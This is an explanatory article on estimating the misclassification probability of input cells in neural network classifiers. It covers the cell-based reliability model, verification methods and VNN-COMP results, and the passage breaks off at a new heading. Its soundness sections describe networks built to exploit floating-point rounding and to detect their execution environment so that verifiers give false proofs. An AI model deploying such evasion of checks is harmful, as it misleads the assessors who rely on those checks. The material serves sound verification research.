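# Formal verification and statistical sampling for estimating the misclassification probability of an input cell

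## The misclassification probability of a cell

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. It may label a camera image "stop sign" or "cycle sign", or a point on a plane "red" or "green". Many classifiers are neural networks, which compute a numerical score for every label and return the one with the highest score. Developers usually report a classifier's accuracy on a test set, a collection of labelled inputs held back from training. That figure is of limited help to an engineer deciding whether to install the classifier in a vehicle, because the test set may not resemble the inputs the vehicle will encounter. The test set also consists of isolated points, and a neural network can label one point correctly and an almost identical neighbour wrongly.

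Reliability engineering uses a different quantity, the probability of failure in use, which depends on the users as well as the software because a fault causes a failure only when someone's input triggers it. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2. The number of faults is therefore a poor guide to reliability. To estimate how often each fault will cause a failure, engineers use an operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs the system will receive in use.

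### The cell-based reliability model

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, brought the operational profile together with evidence about how a classifier behaves in the neighbourhood of each input. Their measure of reliability, λ, is the probability that the classifier mislabels the next input. To estimate it they divide the input space into m small regions, called cells, which do not overlap and together cover the whole space. They assume that each cell has a single correct label. Every cell i then has two numbers attached to it:

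- Op_i, the operational mass of the cell, is the probability that the next input falls in cell i.
- λ_i, the cell misclassification probability, is the probability that the classifier mislabels an input drawn from cell i.

Multiplying the two for each cell and adding up the products gives the reliability figure:

λ = Op_1 λ_1 + Op_2 λ_2 + … + Op_m λ_m = Σ Op_i λ_i

This formula is the law of total probability. If Op(x) is the density of the operational profile at input x, then λ is the integral of Op(x) over the inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Inside cell i, Op(x) equals Op_i times the conditional density of x given that x lies in the cell. The cell therefore contributes Op_i λ_i to the integral, where λ_i is the integral of that conditional density over the cell's misclassified inputs. The formula is exact, so any error comes from the assessor's estimates of Op_i and λ_i.

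In the running example of Zhao and colleagues, which comes from a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, a classifier must label points in a unit square, and the model divides that square into 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. If inputs were equally likely to fall in any cell, each cell would have an operational mass of 0.000016, and a cell with λ_i = 0.01 would add 0.00000016 to λ. A cell with the same λ_i that received a tenth of all inputs would add 0.001.

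In the running example, the weighted sum of the λ_i was about 0.0049, higher than their plain average of about 0.0030, because the errors tended to lie near the boundary between the two classes, where the inputs were also densest. The error on the ordinary test set was 0.018. With MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the weighted figure was lower than the plain average, at about 0.037 compared with 0.107. This comparison is rougher, since Zhao and colleagues had to form the cells in a compressed version of the image space and evaluated only the 170,000 cells with the largest operational mass.

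*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2023) kept the formula and extended the model to larger problems, including a simulated underwater vehicle and a physical ground robot. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applied the same partitioning and weighting to systems built from several language models, using groups of tasks of similar difficulty as the parts instead of small regions of a geometric space.

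Estimating λ_i requires a cell size, a correct label for each cell and the operational masses, all of which rest on assumptions. Zhao and colleagues choose a cell radius below an estimated distance r such that inputs with different correct labels lie at least 2r apart. Yang and colleagues (2020) observed this separation in four image datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. Zhao and colleagues give each cell the label of the data points in it or, if there are none, the majority vote of the classifier's own predictions on random inputs from the cell. They set λ_i = 1 for any cell with conflicting labels. To estimate the operational masses, they fit a smooth density to collected data, assuming that those data represent future use.

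The labels may be wrong. If the classifier is wrong across most of a cell without data, the vote gives the cell the wrong label, and λ_i comes out too low. Zhao himself warns in his 2026 article that closeness alone does not establish that two inputs call for the same answer. Methods for estimating λ_i take the label as given, so any error in it carries over into their results.

### Margins and the distribution inside a cell

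Once the correct label is fixed, the margin g(x) summarizes how the classifier treats an input x. It is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If a network gives the correct class a score of 4.1 and two other classes 3.6 and 0.2, the margin is 0.5. A negative margin means the input is misclassified. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) uses the same quantity with the opposite sign, so larger values are worse, and counts a tie, a margin of exactly zero, as a violation. Zhao and colleagues later used the paper's estimator.

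In terms of the margin, λ_i is the probability that g(X) < 0 when X is a random input from cell i. This probability depends on how X is distributed within the cell, whereas the operational mass determines only how often inputs fall in the cell. Zhao and colleagues assume that X is uniformly distributed within the cell, so parts with equal volume are equally likely to contain it. Under that assumption, λ_i is the volume of the misclassified part of the cell divided by the volume of the whole cell.

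They conjecture that because cells are small, inputs within one may differ only by noise that a uniform distribution can describe. Dong and colleagues add that the assumption needs to be justified in a safety case (the documented argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use), and that real variation in lighting, for example, may follow some other distribution. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue more bluntly in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* that the distribution of small changes to an input is rarely known in practice, and that the uniform and Gaussian distributions common in the literature are merely illustrative.

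### An example cell

A cell with two inputs, x1 and x2, is simple enough to work out by hand. Let each input range from 0 to 1. (In the running example of Zhao and colleagues the unit square is the entire input space; here it is a single cell, with its sides rescaled to length 1, which leaves all proportions unchanged.) There are two classes. The network gives the correct class a constant score of 1 − δ, where δ is a small positive number, and gives the other class the score |x1 − x2|. The margin is therefore

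g = (1 − δ) − |x1 − x2|

A very small neural network can compute this function. The absolute difference |x1 − x2| equals max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2 − x1), and max(0, ·), the rectified linear unit (ReLU), is a standard component of neural networks.

The classifier is at its safest on the diagonal where x1 = x2, with a margin of 1 − δ. It makes errors where the two inputs differ by more than 1 − δ, which happens only close to the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1). At each of these corners the misclassified inputs fill a right-angled triangle whose two short sides have length δ. Each triangle has area δ²/2. The cell has area 1, so with uniformly distributed inputs

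λ_i = δ²

exactly. For δ = 0.1 the cell misclassification probability is 0.01, one input in a hundred. For δ = 0.001 it is 0.000001, one in a million. The point (0.97, 0.02) lies inside an error triangle in the first case, with a margin of −0.05, and well outside it in the second, with a margin of 0.049. The lowest margin anywhere in the cell is −δ, reached at the two corners themselves.

For the same network and cell, the misclassification probability can change a lot if the inputs are not uniformly distributed. Suppose that inputs are denser towards the corner (1, 0), with density 4·x1·(1 − x2) instead of 1. For δ = 0.1, the misclassification probability rises from 0.01 to about 0.0187. If all the inputs fell inside one of the triangles, the probability would be 1, and if they all fell near the diagonal, it would be 0.

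### Whether there is an error, and how many

The misclassification probability λ_i of a cell is the share of its inputs that the classifier gets wrong. An assessor can ask what λ_i is, or only whether it is zero, meaning that the cell contains no misclassified inputs.

A single misclassified point has no volume, but the equivalence still holds because the scores of an ordinary neural network vary continuously with the input. If the margin is negative at one point of the cell, it is negative throughout some neighbourhood of that point. The part of that neighbourhood inside the cell has positive volume, so λ_i is greater than zero under a uniform distribution. Ties are the one exception. With δ = 0, the example cell has a margin of zero at two corners and a positive margin everywhere else, so under the convention of Webb and colleagues it contains violations whose total probability is zero.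 Counting only negative margins as errors removes this exception.

In the example cell, the answer to the yes-or-no question is "yes" for both δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, though λ_i differs by a factor of ten thousand. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) gives a more extreme case, again a small network with two inputs between 0 and 1. On a grid of 10,201 points, the network violates the required property at 8,951, or 87.7 per cent. A program that only decides whether a violation exists would return the same answer for this network as for a cell with one error in a million. Deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the network. Counting the violations is #P-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete for counting problems, and Marzari and colleagues expect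 it to be harder still.

Whether the yes-or-no answer or the share of errors is more useful depends on the threat. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, connects the yes-or-no question with security, where an attacker deliberately searches for an input that fails, and the share of errors with reliability in ordinary operation. Webb and colleagues argue for the share using the example of a network that recognises objects in the path of an autonomous vehicle. They argue that training such a network to be free of errors is almost certainly infeasible, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether it is safe to deploy, and most applications tolerate some risk.

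The reliability model needs a value of λ_i for every cell to compute the sum Σ Op_i λ_i. If verification shows only that a cell contains a misclassified input, λ_i could be anything above 0 and up to 1. If it shows that the cell contains none, λ_i is zero under every distribution of inputs within the cell. The assessor can then drop the assumption that inputs are uniformly distributed there, which a measured share of misclassified inputs would still require.

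Wang and colleagues define a cautious measure of robustness as the lowest probability of a correct label over a set of admissible distributions. If the set is unrestricted, so that it includes distributions concentrated on a single point, this measure coincides with the worst-case one. An assessor who knows nothing about where inputs fall inside a cell can therefore only consider the yes-or-no question of whether the cell contains an error, and must set λ_i to 1 if it does. Values between 0 and 1 come from knowledge of the distribution or an assumption about it.

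The formula does not specify how to find λ_i, and Zhao and colleagues designed this part of the model to be replaceable ("hot-swappable"). In the two-dimensional examples, they sampled random inputs from each cell and counted the errors. For images, they used Webb and colleagues' sampling method, which is designed for rare events. They named formal verification as an alternative, in which a program tries to prove that a region contains no misclassified inputs.

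## How a verifier decides whether a cell contains an error

A verifier computes with ranges of values to find bounds on the scores that hold at every point of a cell. If the margin stays above zero within these bounds, the cell contains no misclassified input. Testing individual points cannot establish this, because untested points always remain between them.

### What goes in and what comes out

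The user gives the verifier three things:

- the network, as a file that lists its layers and weights;
- a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit for each input (a cell of a rectangular grid already has this form);
- a property that the outputs should have throughout the box.

For a classifier, *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) writes the property as h(x) > 0 for all x in the box, where h(x) is the margin g(x). The inequality is strict, so a tie counts as a violation.

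In the standard file format that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe, the user states the property in reverse, by defining a counterexample: an input in the box for which some other class scores at least as high as the correct one. The verifier then returns one of four verdicts:

- "Proved" means that the box contains no counterexample.
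- "Violated" means that it contains one, which the verifier prints. Anyone can check it by running the network on that input.
- "Unknown" means that the method finished without settling the matter.
- "Timeout" means that the time limit ran out first.

Most tools look for a counterexample before they attempt a proof, because the search takes little compute. The usual method is projected gradient descent, which starts from a point in the box and repeatedly steps in the direction in which the margin falls fastest. If a step leaves the box, the method moves the point back to the edge. In the example cell with δ = 0.1, a search might start at (0.6, 0.3), where the margin is 0.6. The margin falls as x1 rises and x2 falls, so the search ends at the corner (1, 0), where the margin is −0.1. With δ = 0.001 it ends at the same corner, with a margin of −0.001, although only one random input in a million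 would be misclassified. In a larger network the search can stop at a local minimum and miss a lower one, so failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists.

Cells can also be defined in a compressed space instead of as boxes of pixels. Zhao and colleagues formed their image cells this way, using a second network, the decoder, to expand each point into an image. A verifier can treat the decoder and the classifier as a single network whose input is a box in the compressed space. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark of this kind, which joins an image generator to a classifier of handwritten digits. Six tools settled all 72 of its instances in 2026. Such a proof covers only the images that the generator can produce.

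### Bounding the margin over a whole cell

The example cell becomes safe if the constant score of the correct class rises to 1.2 (in the earlier notation, δ = −0.2). Written with ReLUs, the margin is then

g = 1.2 − ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1)

The two ReLU terms add up to |x1 − x2|, which is at most 1, so the lowest margin in the cell is 0.2. A verifier has to derive this minimum from the formula.

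The simplest way is interval bound propagation, which computes the range of each operation's output from the ranges of its inputs. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 each lie between −1 and 1. Each ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so its output lies between 0 and 1. The margin is 1.2 minus the two ReLU outputs, which gives a lower limit of 1.2 − 1 − 1 = −0.8. The margin never falls below this limit, but the limit does not rule out a negative margin, so the verifier returns "unknown".

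The limit is loose because interval arithmetic does not track that the two ReLUs share their inputs. A margin of −0.8 would require x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 both to equal 1, which is impossible.

Splitting the cell along x1 = x2 removes the problem. Where x1 ≥ x2, the second ReLU is zero and the first equals x1 − x2, which is at most 1, so the margin is at least 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. Where x1 ≤ x2, the two ReLUs swap roles and the margin is again at least 0.2. The margin is therefore positive in both halves, which together cover the cell, so the cell contains no errors.

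For this network a better bounding method needs no split. Linear bound propagation replaces each ReLU with a pair of straight lines, one that never falls below it and one that never rises above it. If the value z entering a ReLU ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, the upper line joins the two ends of the graph:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The lower line can be any αz with α between 0 and 1. In the example, z = x1 − x2 ranges from −1 to 1, so ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2 and ReLU(−z) ≤ (1 − z)/2. Adding these upper bounds cancels z and gives 1, so the margin is at least 0.2, which is its true minimum. Unlike intervals, the lines preserve the connection between the two neurons, because each line is a formula in x1 and x2.

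In a network with many layers, the procedure works backwards from the margin, substituting the lines for each layer in turn until the limit on the margin is a linear formula in the inputs. To minimise this formula over a box, the procedure sets each input to its lower limit if the input's coefficient is positive and to its upper limit if the coefficient is negative. CROWN, from 2018, is the best-known method of this type. Its refinement, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes α of the lower lines by gradient ascent to make the final limit as high as possible.

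Other verifiers use geometric shapes to track how neurons' values depend on one another. CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes, symmetric shapes built by adding line segments to a centre point. NNV and nnenum use star sets, which can include additional linear constraints.

### Branch and bound

Linear bounds also leave gaps. Suppose that a different network on the same square has the margin

g = 1.2 − ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

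The lowest margin is again 0.2, reached along the whole edge x1 = 1. Both ReLUs receive values between −1 and 1. Their upper lines are (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 and (x1 + x2)/2, which add up to x1 + 0.5, or at most 1.5. The lower bound on the margin is therefore 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3. This improves on the −0.8 from intervals but still does not prove the cell safe.

A complete verifier now splits the problem and bounds each part, continuing until it has settled all of them. For this network it might proceed as follows:

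1. It splits on the sign of x1 − x2. Where x1 ≤ x2, the first ReLU is zero, and the limit is 1.2 − (x1 + x2)/2, which is at least 0.2. This part is proved.
2. Where x1 ≥ x2, the first ReLU equals x1 − x2. The limit is 1.2 − 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2, which drops to −0.3 at the corner (1, 0). This part stays open.
3. It splits the open part on the sign of x1 + x2 − 1. If this is positive, the margin is exactly 2.2 − 2·x1, and if it is negative, the margin is exactly 1.2 − x1 + x2. Neither falls below 0.2 in the box, so both parts are proved.

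This method is called branch and bound. Two ReLUs have four combinations of signs, but three parts were enough here because the first half needed no further split. If a part contains an error, the lower limit there stays below zero no matter how often the verifier splits, and the verifier eventually finds a counterexample.

Branch and bound always terminates for ReLU networks. Once the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed, the network is linear on the remaining part of the cell, and linear programming finds the exact minimum of the margin there. A verifier that bounds the margin only once is incomplete and may return "unknown"; adding branch and bound makes it complete. Smooth components such as the sigmoid cannot be divided into finitely many linear pieces, so splitting may tighten the bounds indefinitely without reaching the exact minimum.

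A verifier can also split the box itself. If the square is cut into four equal quarters, even interval arithmetic can prove that the safe variant of the example cell contains no error, with a limit of 0.2 in each quarter. This works well for a network with two or five inputs, but a small colour image has 3,072 inputs, and halving each of them once would produce 2 to the power 3,072 boxes. PyRAT therefore splits inputs in small problems and ReLUs in larger networks.

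The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and processes large batches of parts in parallel on a graphics processor. The β in its name refers to a method for including the conditions that define a part, such as x1 ≥ x2, when calculating the bounds. NeuralSAT uses a technique from logic solvers, recording combinations of ReLU signs that it has ruled out so that it need not examine them again.

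### Why the worst case takes exponential time

The verifier needs to split a ReLU only if the sign of its input varies within the cell. If k ReLUs need splitting, they have up to 2^k combinations of signs. ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions, has 300 neurons per network, which allows about 10^90 combinations. Good bounds let the verifier rule out almost all of these without examining them, but no known method guarantees this.

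Verification can encode hard problems from logic. Katz and colleagues, who introduced the verifier Reluplex in 2017, first showed how to do this, and the competition includes test problems based on their construction. Each problem starts from a 3-SAT formula, which is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether there is a way to assign true or false to the variables that satisfies every condition.

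Ladner and colleagues explain how to turn such a formula into a network with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. Half of the network evaluates the formula as if every input were exactly 0 or 1. The other half produces a positive output if any input lies strictly in between. Small combinations of ReLUs can do this. For example, x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive between them. The property is violated exactly when the formula has a solution. With v variables and c conditions, the network has only c + 2v hidden neurons, so the translation takes little computation. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, along with every other problem that reduces to it.

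In the 2026 competition, four tools settled all 100 of these problems, which had up to 100 variables. NNV found a counterexample in each of the 50 problems that had one, but could not prove that any of the other 50 had none. A verifier can find an error by happening to search the right path, but to prove there is no error it must rule out every path.

The difficulty of verification also depends on how a network computes its function. Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, rewrites networks so that they compute the same function with more ReLUs of varying sign. This makes verification harder without changing the misclassification probabilities. In 2026, PyRAT settled 78 per cent of that benchmark and α,β-CROWN settled all of it.

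### What current tools can settle

The competition, VNN-COMP, has taken place every year since 2020. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. A correct verdict earns 10 points, "unknown" and "timeout" earn nothing, and a wrong verdict loses 150. The organisers then rescale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool scores 100.

Eight teams entered the 2025 neural network verification competition, and one withdrew. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN won with 1,566.9 points, followed by NeuralSAT (1,430.2), PyRAT (1,228.4), CORA (987.2), NNV (796.4), nnenum (740.3) and SobolBox (593.3). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and more benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again with 2,344.0 points, followed by a newcomer, Vibecheck (2,278.6), then PyRAT (1,813.6) and NeuralSAT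 (1,725.5). A team at Stony Brook University had built Vibecheck in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from Vibecheck in the main track.

The table gives the size of some of the problems and the share that α,β-CROWN settled, either by proof or by counterexample.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Network parameters | Instances | Time limit per instance, 2026 | Settled, 2025 | Settled, 2026 |
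|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 116 s | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 s | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| TinyImageNet (larger photographs) | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 200 | 100 s | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| Vision transformer | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 100 s | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| VGGNet-16 (full-size photographs) | up to 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 1,200 s on average | 100% | 100% |

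In 2026 Vibecheck settled 79.0 per cent of the CIFAR-100 instances, slightly fewer than α,β-CROWN, and 89.0 per cent of the TinyImageNet instances, slightly more than α,β-CROWN. No other tool settled more than 70 per cent of either benchmark. PyRAT settled 43.0 per cent of the CIFAR-100 instances in 2025 and 59.5 per cent in 2026. The comparison between years is rough because the instances in several benchmarks changed.

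The difficulty of verification depends at least as much on the width of the cells and the type of network as on the number of parameters. VGGNet-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its instances are easier because they vary only a single pixel, which leaves most neurons with a fixed sign. The vision transformers are small but hard to verify because they contain products and exponentials that straight lines approximate badly.

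The benchmark designers also removed easy cases. They excluded CIFAR-100 images that plain CROWN could prove without splitting, and in the transformer benchmark they also excluded images for which an attack found a counterexample. An assessor who verifies every cell will encounter many of these easy cases. Ladner and colleagues report one large run without such a filter, in which α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images on each of six classifiers. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems, or 5.0 per cent, and the rate for individual classifiers ranged from 1.3 to 14.3 per cent. This figure is favourable because the classifiers had undergone special training that makes proofs easier. Their accuracy on ordinary test images was between 41 and 85 per cent.

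SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant in 2026, indicates how much branch and bound contributes. It searches for a counterexample, applies CROWN and α-CROWN, and then stops without using branch and bound. It proved 120 instances on a malware classification benchmark, one fewer than α,β-CROWN. On ACAS Xu it proved 54 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 139. It proved none on CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet.

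### Entrants with statistical answers

Two of the seven tools ranked in 2025 could return "proved" without a proof. One of them, SobolBox, treats the network as a black box. It evaluates the network at points spread evenly through the input region, improves the most extreme results by local optimisation, and checks whether the resulting range of outputs satisfies the property. This range can be narrower than the true range but never wider, so it may miss an error. The developer describes SobolBox's "proved" verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound".

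NNV normally uses star sets, but for large networks it also has a mode based on conformal prediction. This technique uses a random calibration sample of outputs to set limits that will contain a new random output with a stated probability. The guarantee applies to random inputs and allows rare errors, so an assessor cannot treat a verdict from this mode as proof that λ_i is zero.

The 2025 results show how much the distinction can matter. Kaulen and colleagues scored that competition twice because, owing to rounding, some counterexamples violated the property on a contestant's hardware but not on the organisers'. The exact rule required an exact violation, while the tolerant rule allowed a discrepancy of 0.000001. On CIFAR-100, NNV returned "proved" for 190 of 200 instances and came first under the exact rule. But α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29 of the 200, and at least 19 of those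 were among NNV's 190. Under the tolerant rule, the organisers judged 19 of NNV's verdicts wrong, and its score on the benchmark fell to zero. They do not state which of NNV's modes produced the verdicts.

SobolBox's wrong answers rose from 55 to 437 under the tolerant rule. The whole increase came from a benchmark of sentence classifiers, where 382 "proved" verdicts changed from correct to wrong. Some of these changes may exaggerate the problem, because a counterexample search that stops as soon as the margin reaches zero will return borderline inputs even if clearer errors exist nearby.

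### How a verdict of "proved" can be wrong

Tools whose method is sound in theory can also give wrong verdicts. A false counterexample does little harm, because the user can detect it by running the network on it. Agate, a 2026 entrant, received 955 penalties, many of them because a last-minute bug garbled the counterexamples it printed. A false proof is more dangerous because it gives the user nothing to check.

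The competition detects a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample to the same instance. In 2023 the verifier Marabou appeared to prove every instance of the vision transformer benchmark, but Zhou and colleagues report that the result later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. In 2026 another tool, ACT, also returned "proved" for all 200 transformer instances, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. ACT proved only 35 instances on CIFAR-100 and received penalties on two other benchmarks. This does not show that its transformer results are wrong, but no tool found a counterexample in that benchmark, so the competition could not have detected an error there.

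Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to close this gap. They choose an input near the edge of a box and train a network to misclassify it by a small amount. At the same time, they train the network to resist attacks everywhere else in the box, reusing attacks from several recent rounds of training so that the network does not forget them. They then discard every case where a stronger attack finds an error. The usual search misses the remaining known counterexamples, so a verifier has to rely on its proof method. Using 206 such counterexamples in 26 networks, they found bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

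The 2025 competition included a 50-instance version of SoundnessBench. α,β-CROWN, whose developers had proposed the benchmark, found a counterexample for every instance. NeuralSAT returned "proved" for 12 instances and CORA for 18. These 30 verdicts all counted as wrong under the tolerant rule, but none did under the exact rule.

#### Rounding errors

Another source of false proofs is the difference between the network the verifier analyses and the one that runs in the product. Most proofs assume exact real arithmetic, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, and round after every operation. If the correct class in the example cell has a constant score of 1.00000001, the margin in exact arithmetic is at least 0.00000001 everywhere, and a verifier can correctly prove the cell safe. Common 32-bit arithmetic rounds 1.00000001 to 1, so the deployed network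 would produce a tie at two corners, which violates the property.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that this gap can be exploited. They efficiently found inputs to an existing network that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims, and they constructed networks that led an incomplete verifier to wrong results.

Verifier developers can respond by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, which guarantees that the limits contain the exact result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that this is not enough, because limits that contain the exact output may not contain the output of the deployed program, which depends on the precision of its numbers and the order in which the hardware adds them. They built networks that detect such features of their environment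 and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. They also argue that guarantees for the deployed program require considerably more computation.

An adversary builds networks like theirs deliberately, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce one. The attack matters most to an assessor who receives a network from an untrusted supplier. In an ordinary network, rounding usually shifts the scores by tiny amounts, so a proved margin of 0.2 is ample but one of 0.0000001 is not. An assessor can allow for rounding by having the verifier prove that the margin exceeds a small positive number instead of zero. This precaution is not a guarantee unless the assessor also has a proven limit on the rounding error.

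The competition's organisers changed their rules in 2026 to deal with borderline cases. A counterexample must now lie exactly within the box. If its output violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool that found it earns full points, but the organisers do not use it to penalise another tool's proof. They acknowledge that the outcome then still depends on the software and hardware that execute the network. The new rule is fairer, but it lets a false proof stand if the only known counterexample is that close to the boundary. A record without penalties is therefore weaker evidence that a tool is reliable on cells with margins near zero.

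### Sound arithmetic and checkable proofs

Some tools account for rounding. PyRAT's developers state that it maintains floating-point soundness when it runs on an ordinary processor. It received no penalties in the main track in 2026, and two in 2025 under the tolerant rule. Szász and colleagues' objection applies to interval analysis and its variants, including zonotopes, so even a verifier that rounds carefully may not cover a product that adds numbers in a different order. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) is part of research that aims to certify the network as a computer actually executes it.

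A simple way to check for software bugs is to run the network on random inputs and compare each neuron's value with the limits the verifier computed for it. A value outside its limits reveals a bug. ACT includes this check, but it can only catch errors that the sampled inputs expose.

A checkable proof gives stronger protection. The verifier records how it split the cell and why each part is safe, and a separate, much simpler program checks the record. For the safe variant of the example cell, the record would list two parts, x1 ≥ x2 and x1 ≤ x2, with a limit of 0.2 for each. The checker would confirm that the parts cover the cell and recompute the two limits. The user then has to trust the checker but not the verifier, which may contain many thousands of lines of optimised code. Zhou and colleagues point out that existing proof-producing methods work only with particular verifiers. The competition's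 organisers list proofs for every "proved" verdict as a long-term goal. Even a correct proof applies only to the checker's model of the network. If that model uses exact arithmetic, it still differs from the deployed program.

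## Turning proofs into bounds on the misclassified share

The reliability model needs a number λ_i for every cell, but a verifier returns only a verdict. "Proved" means λ_i = 0, while "unknown" and "timeout" leave λ_i anywhere from 0 to 1. "Violated" shows only that λ_i > 0, and only if inputs can occur around the counterexample.

An assessor who wants an upper limit on the overall misclassification probability must therefore set λ_i = 1 for a cell with a counterexample, just as for a cell on which the verifier ran out of time. The counterexample still saves work, because the assessor can stop trying to prove the cell free of errors and measure how common they are instead.

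A counterexample also gives a lower limit on λ_i if the assessor knows how fast the margin can change. In the example cell, moving each input by at most r changes |x1 − x2|, and therefore the margin, by at most 2r. With δ = 0.1, the margin at the corner (1, 0) is −0.1, so it stays negative as long as each input is within 0.05 of its value at the corner. These points fill a square of area 0.0025, so λ_i is at least 0.0025 for uniformly distributed inputs. The true value is 0.01. With hundreds of inputs, the same argument gives a box with practically zero volume.

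### Proofs that cover part of a cell

A verifier that fails on a whole cell may succeed on a smaller region inside it. Zhao and colleagues note that the regions verifiers can prove are normally smaller than their cells. Suppose the proved region takes up a share v of the cell's volume. With uniformly distributed inputs, a random input falls in this region with probability v and receives the correct label. All errors lie in the remainder, so

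λ_i ≤ 1 − v

Zhao and colleagues write that the assessor can conservatively set λ_i to the proved proportion of the cell, and Dong and colleagues repeat the advice. This appears to be a slip, since both papers define λ_i as the probability of an error. The proved proportion is a cautious value for the probability of a correct label, 1 − λ_i, so λ_i should be one minus that proportion. Taken literally, the advice would give a fully proved cell λ_i = 1 instead of 0. Worse, it would give λ_i = 0.01 to a cell that is only 1 per cent proved, although the other 99 per cent could be misclassified.

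In the example cell with δ = 0.1, consider a square centred on the point (0.5, 0.5). The two inputs differ most at two of its corners, where the difference equals the side length, so the square is free of errors if its side is at most 0.9. (At exactly 0.9 the margin at those corners is zero, so a verifier that counts ties as violations needs a slightly smaller square.) A square with side 0.9 has area 0.81, which gives λ_i ≤ 0.19. This bound is correct but nineteen times the true value.

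The bound quickly becomes useless as the number of input dimensions grows. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so if the verifier proves a central box with 90 per cent of the cell's side in every direction, the box covers only 0.9^784, or about 10^-36, of the cell's volume. The upper bound on λ_i is then practically 1. To show that λ_i is at most 0.01, the proved box would need 99.9987 per cent of the side, because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional box lies close to its surface, outside the central region.

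The bound from a partial proof also depends on the distribution of inputs, unlike the bound from a proof for the whole cell. For other distributions, v becomes the probability that an input falls in the proved region. If the assessor knows nothing about the distribution, every input might fall in the unproved region, and the bound is again 1.

### Subdividing the cell

A single central box wastes most of what a verifier can establish. A better procedure divides the cell into many boxes and examines each. If the lower limit on the margin is above zero, the box contains no errors. If the upper limit is below zero, the classifier gets every input in the box wrong. (For this it is enough to prove that one particular other class outscores the correct class throughout the box.) All other boxes remain unsettled. The results give a range for λ_i:

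- The lower end is the total probability of the boxes in which every input is an error.
- The upper end is 1 minus the total probability of the boxes without errors.

The width of the range is the total probability of the unsettled boxes.

For the example cell with δ = 0.1, a 10 × 10 grid has boxes with side 0.1. Only the two boxes at the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1) contain negative margins, and each also contains positive ones. Their total area is 0.02, so λ_i lies in [0, 0.02]. With a 20 × 20 grid, each box has an area of 0.0025. Two boxes now consist entirely of errors, apart from a tie at one point, and the boundary runs through four others, so λ_i lies in [0.005, 0.015]. A 100 × 100 grid narrows the range to [0.009, 0.011].

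Changing the input distribution requires no new proofs, because each box keeps its status and only its probability changes. With the density 4·x1·(1 − x2), which is highest at the corner (1, 0), the 20 × 20 grid bounds the misclassification probability within about [0.0095, 0.0276]. The exact value is about 0.0187.

With a uniform grid, most of the computation goes to boxes far from any error, so practical methods split only the unsettled boxes. This works especially well when errors are rare and close together. For δ = 0.001, suppose the verifier uses linear bounds and repeatedly cuts each unsettled box into quarters. After nine rounds it has examined 69 boxes, and only two small squares at the corners remain unsettled, so λ_i is at most their combined area, 0.0000076. The true value is 0.000001, so random testing would need about a million inputs on average to find one error.

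The number of inputs also limits this approach. Unsettled boxes lie along the boundary between correct and incorrect inputs, which is a line in two dimensions and a surface in three. Halving the side length of the boxes roughly halves the width of the range, but with d inputs it multiplies the number of boxes along the boundary by about 2^(d−1). This factor is 2 for two inputs, 16 for five, 256 for nine, and a 236-digit number for 784.

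### Why exact counting is hard

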